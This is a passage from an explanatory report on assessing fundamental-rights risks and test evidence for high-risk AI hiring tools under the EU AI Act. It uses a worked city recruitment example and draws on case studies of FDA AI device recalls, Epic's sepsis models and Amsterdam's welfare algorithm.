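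Awareness of discrimination had grown since FRA's previous study in 2020, and people in employment seemed the most experienced in dealing with bias. But awareness did not always lead to action. One employer had measured bias by sex and age but introduced no new process or policy afterwards. A provider used nationality as a proxy for ethnic origin, because CVs often don't state the latter. A deployer said that "with 10 different other metrics you can tell 10 different stories". Similarly, the same ranking tool could pass or fail depending on the choice of fairness metric.

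Interviewees rarely mentioned other rights. Nobody interviewed about employment mentioned the freedom to choose an occupation or the right to engage in work, both in Article 15 of the Charter. Only one deployer in that area referred to anything like an effective remedy, a complaints procedure on the company's website. Interviewees across the five areas relied heavily on human oversight, and it was usually unclear why they had chosen a particular safeguard or whether anyone had tested it.

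Self-assessments could also contradict outside opinion. A deployer of software that predicts prisoners' behaviour said two audits had found no bias, but an expert told the researchers that the same kind of system appeared to systematically assign higher risk to Roma prisoners. FRA does not establish who was right, but a city that read only the deployer's assessment would not know about the dispute.

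The study covers only four providers and deployers in employment, and FRA says the interviews are not representative. They took place before any FRIA was compulsory, so they can't be used to judge whether Article 27 works. The organisations that agreed to be interviewed were probably more interested in the subject than most, which makes their lack of structured assessments more worrying.

It is less clear how much harm comes from failing to name a right. An employer that tests carefully for discrimination may protect applicants well without citing Article 15. But leaving the right out can mean missing harm to people whom a discrimination test doesn't pick out. For example, the provider may have compared men with women and found no difference, while the tool misreads diplomas from other EU countries. Considering the freedom to seek work in any member state would have prompted somebody to check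 how the tool handles those diplomas.

### Rating risks right by right

Mantelero proposes a method for making these judgements explicit. The assessor first identifies which rights the system could affect, then rates each one separately. Likelihood has two components:

- **Probability:** how likely the adverse outcome is.
- **Exposure:** how many of the people concerned it could affect.

Severity also has two:

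- **Gravity:** how serious the harm would be for them.
- **Effort:** how hard it would be to overcome the harm and reverse its effects.

Each component receives a grade from low to very high. One table combines probability and exposure into a grade for likelihood, a second combines gravity and effort into a grade for severity, and a third combines those two grades into the risk to that right. The assessor then plans measures and rates the risk again. The grades only show order, so "high" is not twice "medium", and the method does not add the risks to different rights into a total score.

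The main advantage is that a reader can see what the assessor expects a safeguard to change. Suppose the city lets applicants challenge a rejection before it fills the post. The tool is just as likely to overlook them, but a recruiter can still correct the mistake, so the grade for effort should fall. If the city accepts complaints only after it has hired somebody, that grade should stay high.

Exposure is harder to apply. Suppose that in a test on 1,200 old applications, the tool overlooks 36 of the 60 qualified people who have long gaps in their CVs. That is 3 per cent of all applicants but 60 per cent of the qualified people with gaps. The city should use the second figure when it assesses discrimination, because the first would give a small group a low risk rating just for being small. Probability and exposure also overlap when a tool ranks thousands of people. Such a tool will almost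 certainly wrong somebody, so the assessor has to say whether "probability" means the chance of any such error or the chance of one affecting a particular applicant.

### Can rights be scored?

Some lawyers object to the whole exercise because a right is supposed to protect a person even when infringing it would benefit many others, whereas risk management involves deciding how much harm is acceptable. Under Article 52 of the Charter, a limitation on a right must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and be necessary and proportionate. Some rights, such as the ban on torture, allow no limitation. A "low" risk rating cannot make an unlawful practice lawful, and good data protection cannot compensate an applicant for discrimination. Ratings may also make an assessor's guesses look like measurements.

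Mantelero's method partly addresses this by rating each right separately, so a good grade for privacy can't cancel out a bad one for equality. It also uses grades in words, which imply less precision than a score of 7.4. Even without ratings, a city with one trained recruiter and five possible safeguards has to decide which risk to tackle first, and a written grade lets others dispute that decision. Courts also consider how serious an interference is when they judge whether it is proportionate.

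The objection about unlawful practices still stands, and the best response is to check first whether the practice is legal. If the tool would reject applicants because they are disabled, the city should not go on to estimate how many it would reject. Ratings are useful for the risks that remain after that check, mainly for deciding which safeguards matter most.

FRA's approach shows how difficult the boundary is. FRA treats any potential interference with a right as a risk, asks organisations to judge how severe and how likely a violation would be, and leaves it to the courts to decide whether there is a violation. This division of powers is correct, but the city has to decide whether to use the tool before any court has ruled. In its last step, FRA therefore asks whether the interference is necessary, and whether the risks are acceptable given the benefits and the alternatives that don't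 use AI. This step goes further than Article 27 and is probably the most useful addition a city could make to the official list.

### A short assessment for the city

Suppose the city wants to use the tool to hire care workers. The figures here are invented, but a real assessment would need figures of the same kind.

**Process and frequency**

The city runs six recruitment rounds a year with about 400 applications each. The tool recommends the top 100, and a recruiter reads those files and decides whom to invite. Reading all 400 at three minutes each would take 20 hours.

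**Affected groups.** All applicants are affected. The city pays particular attention to people whose CVs have long gaps because of illness, disability or child care, and to people with diplomas from other EU countries.

The instructions for use contain accuracy figures and warnings about foreseeable misuse. The city also asks the provider for recall and selection rates for care jobs, the version tested, the number of people in each group, and an explanation of how the tool treats gaps and foreign qualifications. The provider has good results for office jobs, but its test data include only a few care workers, and it has no results by country of diploma.

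In the city's own test, two recruiters judge 1,200 old applications without seeing the tool's scores or the original decisions. They consider 300 applicants qualified. The city then runs the tool on the same applications.

| Qualified applicants | Number | Recommended by the tool | Overlooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a long gap | 240 | 168 (70%) | 72 (30%) |
| With a long gap | 60 | 24 (40%) | 36 (60%) |

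Testing directly for disability bias would require health data, which the law protects more strictly. One of FRA's interviewees in employment called this a paradox, because an organisation needs sensitive data to prove that it is not discriminating. The European Parliament and Council explain that the Omnibus now allows deployers of high-risk systems to process such data exceptionally, under strict safeguards, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It does not require them to do so.

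The first right is **non-discrimination (Article 21 of the Charter)**. A qualified applicant with a long employment gap is twice as likely to be overlooked as one without. The city rates the likelihood of harm as high. It also rates the gravity as high, because it is the largest employer of care workers in the area and applicants have few alternatives. An employment gap is not itself a protected characteristic, but a disadvantage linked to disability or sex can amount to indirect discrimination unless the employer can justify it.

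**The second right is the freedom to seek work in another member state (Article 15).** Only nine qualified people in the old files have diplomas from other EU countries, and the provider has no figures, so the city can't tell whether the tool treats such applicants fairly. It should not record this as a low risk, so it decides that a recruiter will read all their files, about 20 in each round, whatever their score.

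**Human oversight.** The recruiter may override any ranking and must have time to do so. In each round, the recruiter also reads 40 randomly chosen files that the tool did not recommend, without seeing their scores. If the test is a good guide, about 36 of the 300 people not recommended in each round are qualified, and the sample would include about five of them. The city can use the sample to detect that the tool is missing qualified people, but most of those people will still be missed.

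**Complaint route.** The job advertisement and the rejection letter both tell applicants about the tool. As a member of the public in Spain pointed out in FRA's interviews, people can't complain about a system they have never heard of. Applicants have ten days to object, and the city doesn't fill any post until that period ends. A recruiter who didn't handle the original application reviews the file without the score and can add the person to the interview list. The letter gives the contact details of the equality body. The head of personnel can suspend the tool if complaints show a pattern.

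Before running the test, the city decided not to use the tool for care jobs if it recommended qualified applicants with long gaps at less than nine-tenths of the rate for others. The ratio is 40 to 70, or 0.57, so the tool fails. The city chose this threshold itself, and meeting it would not have proved that the tool was lawful.

The city could try again with a recruiter reading every file that has a long gap. If a fifth of applicants have one, this would add as many as 80 files, or four hours, to each round. The recruiter would already be reading the 100 recommended files, the 40 random ones and the 20 with foreign diplomas, so the total would be up to 240 files and 12 hours, compared with 20 hours without the tool. That saves a modest amount of time at most, about eight hours a round or 48 a year, while the test alone took the two recruiters 120 hours. Several cities could share the work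 of testing if their applicants and posts were similar enough. For this city on its own, reading all 400 files is the better choice. Even after a favourable test, the city would have needed a trial in use before full deployment, as Amsterdam found with a welfare-screening system that it later abandoned.

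## What a test result shows about a system in use

Suppose the ranking tool's provider sends the city a good test report. Before marketing version 3.1, the provider ran it on 5,000 old applications from several customers. The tool recommended 80 per cent of the qualified applicants and left 90 per cent of the unqualified ones off its list. The first figure is the tool's *sensitivity*, or recall, and the second is its *specificity*. The city wants to know what to expect when 400 people apply for its next round of care jobs.

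The provider's figures apply to that round only if several conditions hold. The test must have used enough applications, similar to the city's, and the right definition of "qualified". In the round itself, a similar share of applicants must be qualified, their files must reach the tool in a similar form, and recruiters must use the list as the provider assumed. Any of these conditions can fail even if the provider tested honestly and competently.

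### Who was in the sample, and how many

Suppose the tool finds 85 per cent of qualified office workers but only 60 per cent of qualified care workers. If four-fifths of the qualified people in the test had applied for office jobs and the rest for care jobs, the overall figure is 80 per cent. The city is recruiting only care workers, so it should expect the tool to find 60 per cent of the qualified applicants.

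If the provider reports results for each type of job, the city can recalculate the average for its own mix of jobs, but it can't account for a type that was missing from the test. A larger sample wouldn't fix this, because testing 50,000 applications for office jobs would only give a more precise estimate of how the tool performs on office jobs. The relevant differences may also be less obvious than job type or sex. For skin cancer apps, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues mention the device that took the picture. For the ranking tool, it might be the website people applied through.

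Even a representative sample can be too small. Suppose a test included 80 qualified applicants over 55, and the tool overlooked eight of them. The error rate is 10 per cent, but another 80 similar people could easily have produced five errors or thirteen. The standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*), where *p* is the error rate and *n* is the number of people. Here it is about 3.4 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a rough 95 per cent interval of 3 to 17 per cent. That shortcut is unreliable for small samples. The score interval is a better method and gives about 5 to 19 per cent. The "95 per cent" means that intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated samples.

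If the provider had set an error limit of 15 per cent, it could not claim to have shown that the tool meets it for older applicants. With 80 errors among 800 people, the interval would be about 8 to 12 per cent, and the provider could make that claim. Testing ten times as many people only reduces the interval to about a third of its width, which is why results for small groups are so often missing or vague.

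A small group can still be enough to show that a tool fails a requirement if the difference is large. The city's own test had only 60 qualified applicants with long gaps in their CVs. The tool recommended 40 per cent of them, with an interval of 29 to 53 per cent, and 70 per cent of the other qualified applicants, with an interval of 64 to 75 per cent. Even the ends of the intervals most favourable to the tool, 53 and 64 per cent, give a ratio of 0.83, below the 0.9 the city had required.

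A test can miss rare failures. For example, the tool might occasionally fail to open a CV and drop the applicant without warning. If the provider ran 3,000 CVs and this never happened, the true rate could still be about 0.1 per cent, since at that rate the chance of seeing no failures is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. (The usual shortcut for this upper estimate is to divide three by the number of trials.) A rate of 0.1 per cent would mean two or three lost applicants a year for the city, which receives 2,400 applications, and a thousand for a national job site with a million applications.

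The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the provider had produced its 3,000 CVs by changing the name on each of 300 originals ten times, a file that opened once would probably open every time. The test would then provide little more evidence than 300 independent trials, and the failure rate could be close to 1 per cent.

### What "qualified" means in the test

The provider's test labels each applicant as qualified or not, usually according to whether a recruiter invited the person. Suppose past recruiters misjudged a quarter of the applicants, and the tool agrees with the recruiters on 90 per cent of applicants. The provider would report 90 per cent accuracy. The tool's real accuracy could be from 65 per cent, if the recruiters were right every time the two disagreed, to 85 per cent, if they were wrong every time. A tool that judged every applicant correctly would agree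 with these recruiters only 75 per cent of the time, so it would score lower than the provider's tool.

Better labels would come from how people performed in the job, but employers have this information only for the people they hired. Statisticians call this problem *selective labels*.

Suppose an employer hired 100 of 1,000 past applicants, and 80 of those hired did well. The provider runs its tool on all 1,000 files, and the tool recommends 200 people. Sixty of them are among those hired, and 54 of these did well, a success rate of 90 per cent. Of the 40 hired people whom the tool would have left out, only 26 did well. These results favour the tool, but they include outcomes for only 60 of the 200 people it recommends, because the employer rejected the other 140. The success rate for all 200 could be anywhere from 27 per cent, if none of those 140 would have done well, to 97 per cent, if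 all of them would have, and the data alone can't narrow that range.

Assuming that rejected applicants resemble those hired would narrow the uncertainty, but recruiters rejected them for reasons, some of which aren't in the CV. For example, recruiters may have hired people with long employment gaps only when a former employer praised them by phone. Those people would have done well, and a tool trained on the results might treat a gap as harmless or even as a good sign. That may not hold for applicants without such a reference.

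*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for human oversight, describes a system that scores recorded job interviews, and the example has the same difficulty. It names the risk that the system underrates applicants, but the outcomes it lists are time to hire and the later job performance of those hired. Applicants rejected because they were underrated would not appear in the job performance data.

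Real platforms often have even less information to work with. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, whose recruiters contact suitable people about vacancies. Jobindex doesn't know whom the companies hire. It trained its recommendation system on the replies of people its recruiters had contacted. During the study period, 15 per cent of those contacted replied positively, 14 per cent negatively and 71 per cent not at all. These training labels cover only people whom a recruiter picked and who replied. They are also closer to a measure of interest in the job than of ability.

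An employer can reduce the problem by assessing some of the applicants it would otherwise ignore. The city's plan to read 40 randomly chosen files from outside the recommended list would give it a recruiter's opinion of those applicants. Inviting a few of them to a practical exercise would give it better evidence. The city would have to hire some of them to see how they perform in the job, and few employers would do that for the sake of a test.

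### When fewer applicants are qualified

Even a tool that kept its sensitivity and specificity could become much less useful in the city, because the share of qualified applicants there differs from the share in the test. The calculation is the same as the earlier one, where a difference in that share between two groups of applicants made recommendations less reliable for one of them. The table shows 1,000 applicants in each case.

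| | In the test | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 200 (20%) | 50 (5%) |
| Qualified and recommended (80%) | 160 | 40 |
| Unqualified but recommended (10%) | 80 | 95 |
| Share of those recommended who are qualified | 67% | 30% |
| Share of all applicants classified correctly | 88% | 89.5% |

A recruiter used to finding two good files in every three would now find fewer than one in three. Overall accuracy would rise slightly, because most applicants are now unqualified and the tool is good at leaving them out, so city staff who monitored only accuracy would think the tool had improved.

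This assumes that the tool recommends everyone above a fixed score. The city instead uses a list of fixed length, the top 100 of 400 applicants. If 5 per cent of the applicants are qualified, that is only 20 people, so even a perfect tool would give the recruiter a list with 80 unqualified applicants.

The share of qualified applicants can fall for ordinary reasons, such as a job site that lets people apply with one click. The use of AI may also change who applies. In *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, Rau and Rilke (2026) suggest that language models may have their largest effect on hiring before screening starts. They designed an online experiment in which people decided whether to apply when a human, a language model or both would evaluate them.

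Sensitivity and specificity can also shift. If one-click applications bring in many unqualified people with polished CVs, the tool may wrongly recommend 20 per cent of unqualified applicants instead of 10 per cent. With 5 per cent of applicants qualified, only 17 per cent of those recommended would be qualified.

### The same person in a different file

The tool has to extract applicants' education and experience from a document before it can rank them. Forster and colleagues warn that layout, language, formatting and cultural conventions can erase or distort this information. If a chatbot interviews applicants, a model that rewards confident self-presentation may record fewer skills for people who are cautious or writing in a second language.

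The effect on a test result can be large. Suppose a third of the city's qualified applicants use an old form from the local job centre, and the tool loses part of their work history. If the tool finds 35 per cent of these applicants and 80 per cent of the rest, its sensitivity is 65 per cent, even though the ranking model works exactly as it did in the provider's test. A simple check is to copy the content of 100 CVs into the old form and compare the scores. Forster and colleagues propose a similar test for language, in which the tester swaps only the gendered expressions.

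### What recruiters do with the list

An applicant needs an invitation, and the tool only supplies a recommendation. Write *r* for the tool's recall, *a* for the chance that a recruiter invites a qualified person who is on the list, and *b* for the chance that a recruiter invites a qualified person who is not on it. Then:

- share of qualified applicants invited = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b*

Suppose a tool has a recall of 80 per cent. If recruiters invite 90 per cent of the qualified people on its list and never look beyond it, they will invite 72 per cent of all qualified applicants. If the tool's recall is only 70 per cent, but recruiters invite the same share of the qualified people on the list and also find half of those in the remaining files, they will invite 78 per cent, so the more accurate model produces the worse outcome. Testing the model alone can't show this, because *a* and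 *b* depend on the recruiters.

Assessment methods tend to check the model separately from the final product. Buscemi and colleagues make this distinction, and they count how people interact with the system as part of the product. Their only accuracy check is on the model, and none of their checks on human oversight measures whether that oversight improves decisions.

Recruiters may pass on the tool's mistakes. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose candidates with and without AI recommendations. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview in each of four trials, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Four of the five had equal credentials, and names and affiliations signalled their race. People chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates without recommendations, but when the recommendations were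 biased, their choices followed the bias, whichever group it favoured. HR Dive reports that participants followed even severely biased recommendations about 90 per cent of the time.

If the city had tested these participants on their own, it would have found little sign of bias and might have trusted them to correct the tool. The experiment was artificial, though. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) explains that the researchers simulated the AI to stay close to the rates of bias from their large earlier study, and used AI-written CVs for greater control. Nobody got or lost a job, so participants may have taken less care than a recruiter would, although the difference may be small for a recruiter with four hundred files and a deadline.

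At Jobindex, by contrast, human involvement brought selection closer to gender parity. Kaya and Bogers examined 58,765 vacancies over 27 months and compared women's and men's chances of being selected from the database, using a ratio in which 1 means parity. In the 37,070 cases where recruiters looked at the system's recommendations, contacting the top candidates automatically would have given a ratio of 0.710. After the recruiters made their own choices and searched for more people, the ratio was 0.854. When recruiters ignored the recommendations, it was 0.813.

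The improvement from 0.710 to 0.854 is fairly convincing because both figures come from the same vacancies. The comparison with 0.813 is weaker because recruiters chose whether to use the recommendations for each vacancy, often based on its difficulty or industry. One of the researchers works for Jobindex. The study measured gender balance rather than whether the right people were contacted.

Jobindex recruiters could search more than 180,000 CVs themselves, with names and photographs hidden, while participants in the experiment saw only the five candidates. The people the recruiters found by searching after they had seen the recommendations had a ratio of 0.876, compared with 0.791 for those they chose from the recommended list. This difference between the settings may matter to the city, because a city recruiter who reads only the top 100 files is closer to the participants in the experiment.

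### Internal, external and local validation

Researchers distinguish tests by where the data come from. In *internal validation*, developers hold back part of the data they collected for training and test the system on it. This shows whether the system has learned patterns that hold beyond its training examples. But with a hiring system, for example, the held-back applications come from the same employers and recruiters as the training data, so the system can score well by learning habits peculiar to them.

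*External validation* uses data from a different source, such as employers that supplied no training data. If the provider tested the tool at three such employers and found recall of 62, 74 and 79 per cent, the spread would be more useful to the city than the average of 72, because recall evidently depends on the employer. The city should ask what it has in common with the employer where recall was 62 per cent.

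*Local validation* uses data from the place where the system will run. The city had two recruiters judge 1,200 of its old applications for care jobs. The tool recommended 192 of the 300 people they considered qualified, a recall of 64 per cent, well below the 80 per cent in the provider's report. Local validation accounts for differences in applicants and file formats much better than the other two, but it is expensive, and a single employer rarely has enough cases to examine small groups.

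A test on old files also leaves out how recruiters react to the ranking. The city could first run the tool on new applications without showing anyone the scores, to check that it works on current files. It could then use the tool in randomly chosen recruitment rounds and compare whom recruiters invite with and without it. With six rounds a year, this comparison would take a long time to give a clear answer.

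### Benchmarks for language models

A provider may build its ranking tool on a general-purpose language model and quote that model's scores on well-known benchmarks in its brochure. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which developers use mainly to compare models. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues see a mismatch, because a high-risk use requires evidence about a particular application, and a comparison between models doesn't provide it.

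*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines whether benchmarks measure what their makers say they do, a property called *construct validity*. One of its examples is GSM8K, which is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. It consists of school maths word problems, and a model scores a point if its answer exactly matches the correct one. A high score supports a claim about mathematical reasoning only if such problems are a good sample of it. Using that score to support a claim about choosing care workers would require further evidence that the two abilities are correlated.

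A team of 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31 per cent of the articles compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. Only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53 per cent offered evidence that the benchmark was valid.

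A score can also reflect abilities that the test wasn't meant to measure. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a particular format, so a model can lose points for formatting even if it solved the problem. Scores can overstate ability too. Exams that forbid calculators use numbers that are easy to calculate with, and success on them doesn't predict how a model will handle harder ones.

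The review covers articles from 2018 to 2024, so newer benchmarks may be better. Some of the judgements were also difficult, and two reviewers who read the same 46 articles agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The figures therefore give a rough idea of how common these problems are. The more basic problem for the city is that even a perfectly valid test of reasoning would not measure what the city needs to know.

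The provider should instead test the complete tool, including its instructions to the model, on applications for the relevant kind of job. Language models can react to small changes in wording, so the provider should also check whether a rephrased CV keeps its place in the ranking.

### What the AI Act requires of tests

Under Article 9 of the Act, the provider must test the system before marketing it, to choose suitable measures against risks and to ensure that it performs consistently for its intended purpose. The text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page requires tests against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined beforehand. The article doesn't explain the phrase, but a sensible reading would be a limit together with a degree of certainty, for instance that the provider is 95 per cent confident that the system overlooks fewer than 15 per cent of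 qualified applicants over 55. A system that overlooked eight of 80 such applicants in a test would then fail. A provider could also read the phrase as a 15 per cent limit on the observed rate alone, in which case the same result would pass.

Article 10 requires test data to be sufficiently representative and to have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used, although a combination of datasets can meet this requirement. The European Commission's *Article 10* page shows that the provider must also state its assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. For example, if the data count candidates as "qualified" because a recruiter invited them, the provider should have to say so. The data must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting, but only as far as the intended purpose requires.

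The data the provider needs therefore depends on how it words that purpose. It needs data on care workers if it sells the tool for recruitment in general, but not if it specifies office jobs. In the second case, a city that ranks care workers with the tool is using it outside its intended purpose.

Article 15 requires the provider to state the tool's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 15* page lists no explicit duty to report an uncertainty interval, the number of people tested or the share who were qualified. Without these, the city can't use "80 per cent sensitivity" to work out how many useful files to expect.

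None of the three articles requires the provider to try the tool in real conditions. Article 9 permits such a trial under the rules in Article 60. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, the provider must submit a plan to the market surveillance authority. If the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval. The trial can last up to six months and be extended by up to six more. Participants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the tool's output.

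Such a trial is the best opportunity before marketing to see how recruiters use the tool, but the safeguards limit what it can show. The city would receive about 1,200 applications in six months. If 60 per cent of the applicants agreed to take part, the trial would include 720 people, about 36 of them with diplomas from other EU countries, of whom perhaps nine would be qualified. People who fear that the tool will put them at a disadvantage may be the most likely to refuse. To keep the results reversible, the city might also have a recruiter read every file, but the trial would then not reproduce the time pressure under which recruiters normally rely on a ranking. Six months is also too short to learn how well most of the new employees do their work. The safeguards are still justified because the participants are applying for real jobs.

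Providers can also carry out real-world tests in a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which an authority supervises the development of a new system for a limited time. The Commission adopted detailed rules for sandboxes on 10 November 2026, and member states should have at least one by August 2027. According to the recitals, reproduced in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), completing a sandbox does not count as approval or create a presumption of conformity. Authorities and notified bodies should still take the resulting reports favourably into account, which could speed up the provider's conformity assessment.

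### The narrowest claim

A sound test report lets a reader identify the version, the applications, the source of the labels, the way the tester used the output, and the uncertainty. If the city tested version 3.1, its test directly supports only a claim about how that version performed on 1,200 of the city's old applications for care jobs. The tested version selected 100 of every 400 applicants and recommended 64 per cent of all the applicants whom two recruiters considered qualified, with a 95 per cent interval of 58 to 69 per cent. Any broader claim needs further support. To predict next year's results, the city has to assume that similar people will apply. To predict invitations, it needs evidence about its recruiters, and to predict good care, it needs evidence about how people perform once hired.

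## How approved and tested systems have performed in use

Nobody can yet compare declarations under the AI Act with results, because the duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027. The evidence on how documented performance compares with performance in use comes from AI medical devices in the United States, hospital software that its developer tested itself, and public services in Amsterdam and Barcelona. Their failure rates don't apply to a ranking tool sold in Europe, because the law, the product and the users are different. But the tool's provider may well repeat the mistakes that caused those failures, since it will also test on past cases, choose its own measures and report its own results.

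### Recalls of AI medical devices

Most AI medical devices reach US hospitals through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The manufacturer doesn't have to test the device prospectively, meaning on new patients as they come in for care. The title of *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* suggests that hardly any of these devices have been tested prospectively to see whether patients do better.

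*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 FDA-cleared devices to the agency's recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3 per cent), many of them more than once. Of the 182 recalls, 109 concerned diagnostic or measurement errors, and 43 per cent came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

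Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for manufacturer type, year of clearance and medical specialty. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch quickly. Their devices may also be in more hospitals, where more people can notice a fault, and the analysis didn't adjust for the number of units in use. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

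Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The threefold difference between the first two rows shrank when the researchers adjusted for other device features. They estimated that a typical radiology device combining software and hardware had a one-year recall risk of 3.7 per cent with a clinical study and 4.9 per cent without one, but the intervals around these figures are wide and overlap. Recalls for hardware problems, such as a faulty cable, are not evidence about the algorithm, and they may account for some of the raw difference. Manufacturers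 had recalled 12.1 per cent of the devices that included hardware but only 2.1 per cent of the standalone software.

The adjustment may also hide part of a real effect, because the statistical model controls for problems that users and manufacturers had reported. If clinical studies prevent recalls by preventing those problems, the estimate leaves out some of the studies' benefit.

Ren and colleagues' main finding is that devices with missing information about clinical studies had a higher risk of recall. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of recall over time, was 1.39. Its interval of 0.84 to 3.52 includes 1, which would mean no difference. They counted a factor as raising the risk if they were at least 80 per cent sure that it did, which is a lenient standard.

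Both papers are consistent with clinical testing catching faults before sale, but neither establishes that it does, since companies that pay for clinical studies may also be more careful in other ways. The papers study largely the same devices, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. A reported study may also contain little information. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, which supplied the recall data for Ren and colleagues, found any details of the study's design for only 4 of the 13 recalled devices with a clinical study.

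Recalls are also a poor measure of how well a device works. Manufacturers recall a device after somebody notices a problem, and nobody may ever notice if a model misses one tumour in ten more than it should. Lee and colleagues also left out software updates that manufacturers had not labelled as recalls, so their data would not include a company that quietly fixed its model, as the ranking tool's provider could also do.

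### Epic's first sepsis model

Epic Systems sells electronic health records to hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that uses those records to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The FDA had not cleared the model as a medical device. Hospitals relied on Epic's own documentation, which gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. (AUROC measures how well a model ranks people, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.)

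In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital admissions. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists the model's AUROC in that test as 0.63, its sensitivity as 33 per cent and its specificity as 83 per cent. About 6.6 per cent of the admissions involved sepsis, and only 12 per cent of the model's alerts were correct. Out of 1,000 admissions, the model would have flagged 22 of the 66 with sepsis, missed the other 44, and raised false alarms for about 159 others.

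Later studies found results similar to Michigan's. At nine other hospitals, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Patel and colleagues pooled the three studies that met their criteria, covering more than 920,000 patients, and got an AUROC of 0.65, well below the range in Epic's documentation.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, list some likely reasons. Epic had compared the predictions with labels that didn't come from clinical criteria. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor, but a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so part of the model's apparent accuracy came from the doctor's judgment. A tool that ranks job applicants could have the same fault if its data included recruiters' notes about interviews they had already arranged. It would do very well on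 old files and much worse on new applications, which have no such notes yet.

### A second version that matched its documentation

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different method, and each hospital can adjust it with its own historical data. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites.

Wong and colleagues tested this version prospectively at four US health systems, on 227,091 patient encounters between 2023 and 2025. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, so the model ranked patients about as well as Epic had reported, or better. The old model ran in the background on the same patients and scored lower at every site, with a range of 0.65 to 0.84.

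This is good evidence that a developer's figures can hold up in new hospitals, but the model may still be hard to use. With the alert threshold set to detect 60 per cent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of the patients flagged had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 in one hospital system and 37 in another. A hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could have missed many more patients or raised many more false alarms.

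The AUROC also excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, when Epic advises against using scores if no blood count is available. At Michigan, these patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases. If the model caught 60 per cent of the rest, it caught about 42 per cent of all sepsis cases there.

The study may have overstated the model's accuracy, because the definition of sepsis depended partly on whether doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt those orders. Sepsis rates didn't change significantly after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own patients, so the results don't apply to hospitals that install it without this adjustment. The study wasn't designed to show whether fewer patients died.

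Another Epic product, the Deterioration Index, predicts which patients will need intensive care or die. Epic's figures from three sites give an average AUROC of 0.80, and Patel and colleagues calculated a pooled AUROC of 0.79 from seven outside studies with about 543,000 patients. Results at individual sites ranged from 0.63, among 500 patients with COVID-19, to 0.85. Epic's average was accurate overall, but it would have misled some hospitals about how well the index worked for their own patients.

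### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing an algorithm for welfare applications in 2019. Caseworkers were sending suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those cases. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city also wanted to protect applicants, who have to repay any benefits they receive in error.

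Trouw, MIT Technology Review and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports examined the project together, with the city's cooperation. *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review article republished by the Pulitzer Center, reports that the city chose a type of model whose predictions people can inspect as a safeguard. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. The city also tried to avoid proxies such as postal codes.

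Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's register, lists assessments including one on data protection impact and one on human rights impact. One employee would check each flagged application before a full investigation began, a second would investigate it, and a third would make the final decision. Staff would also be trained to avoid trusting the model too much.

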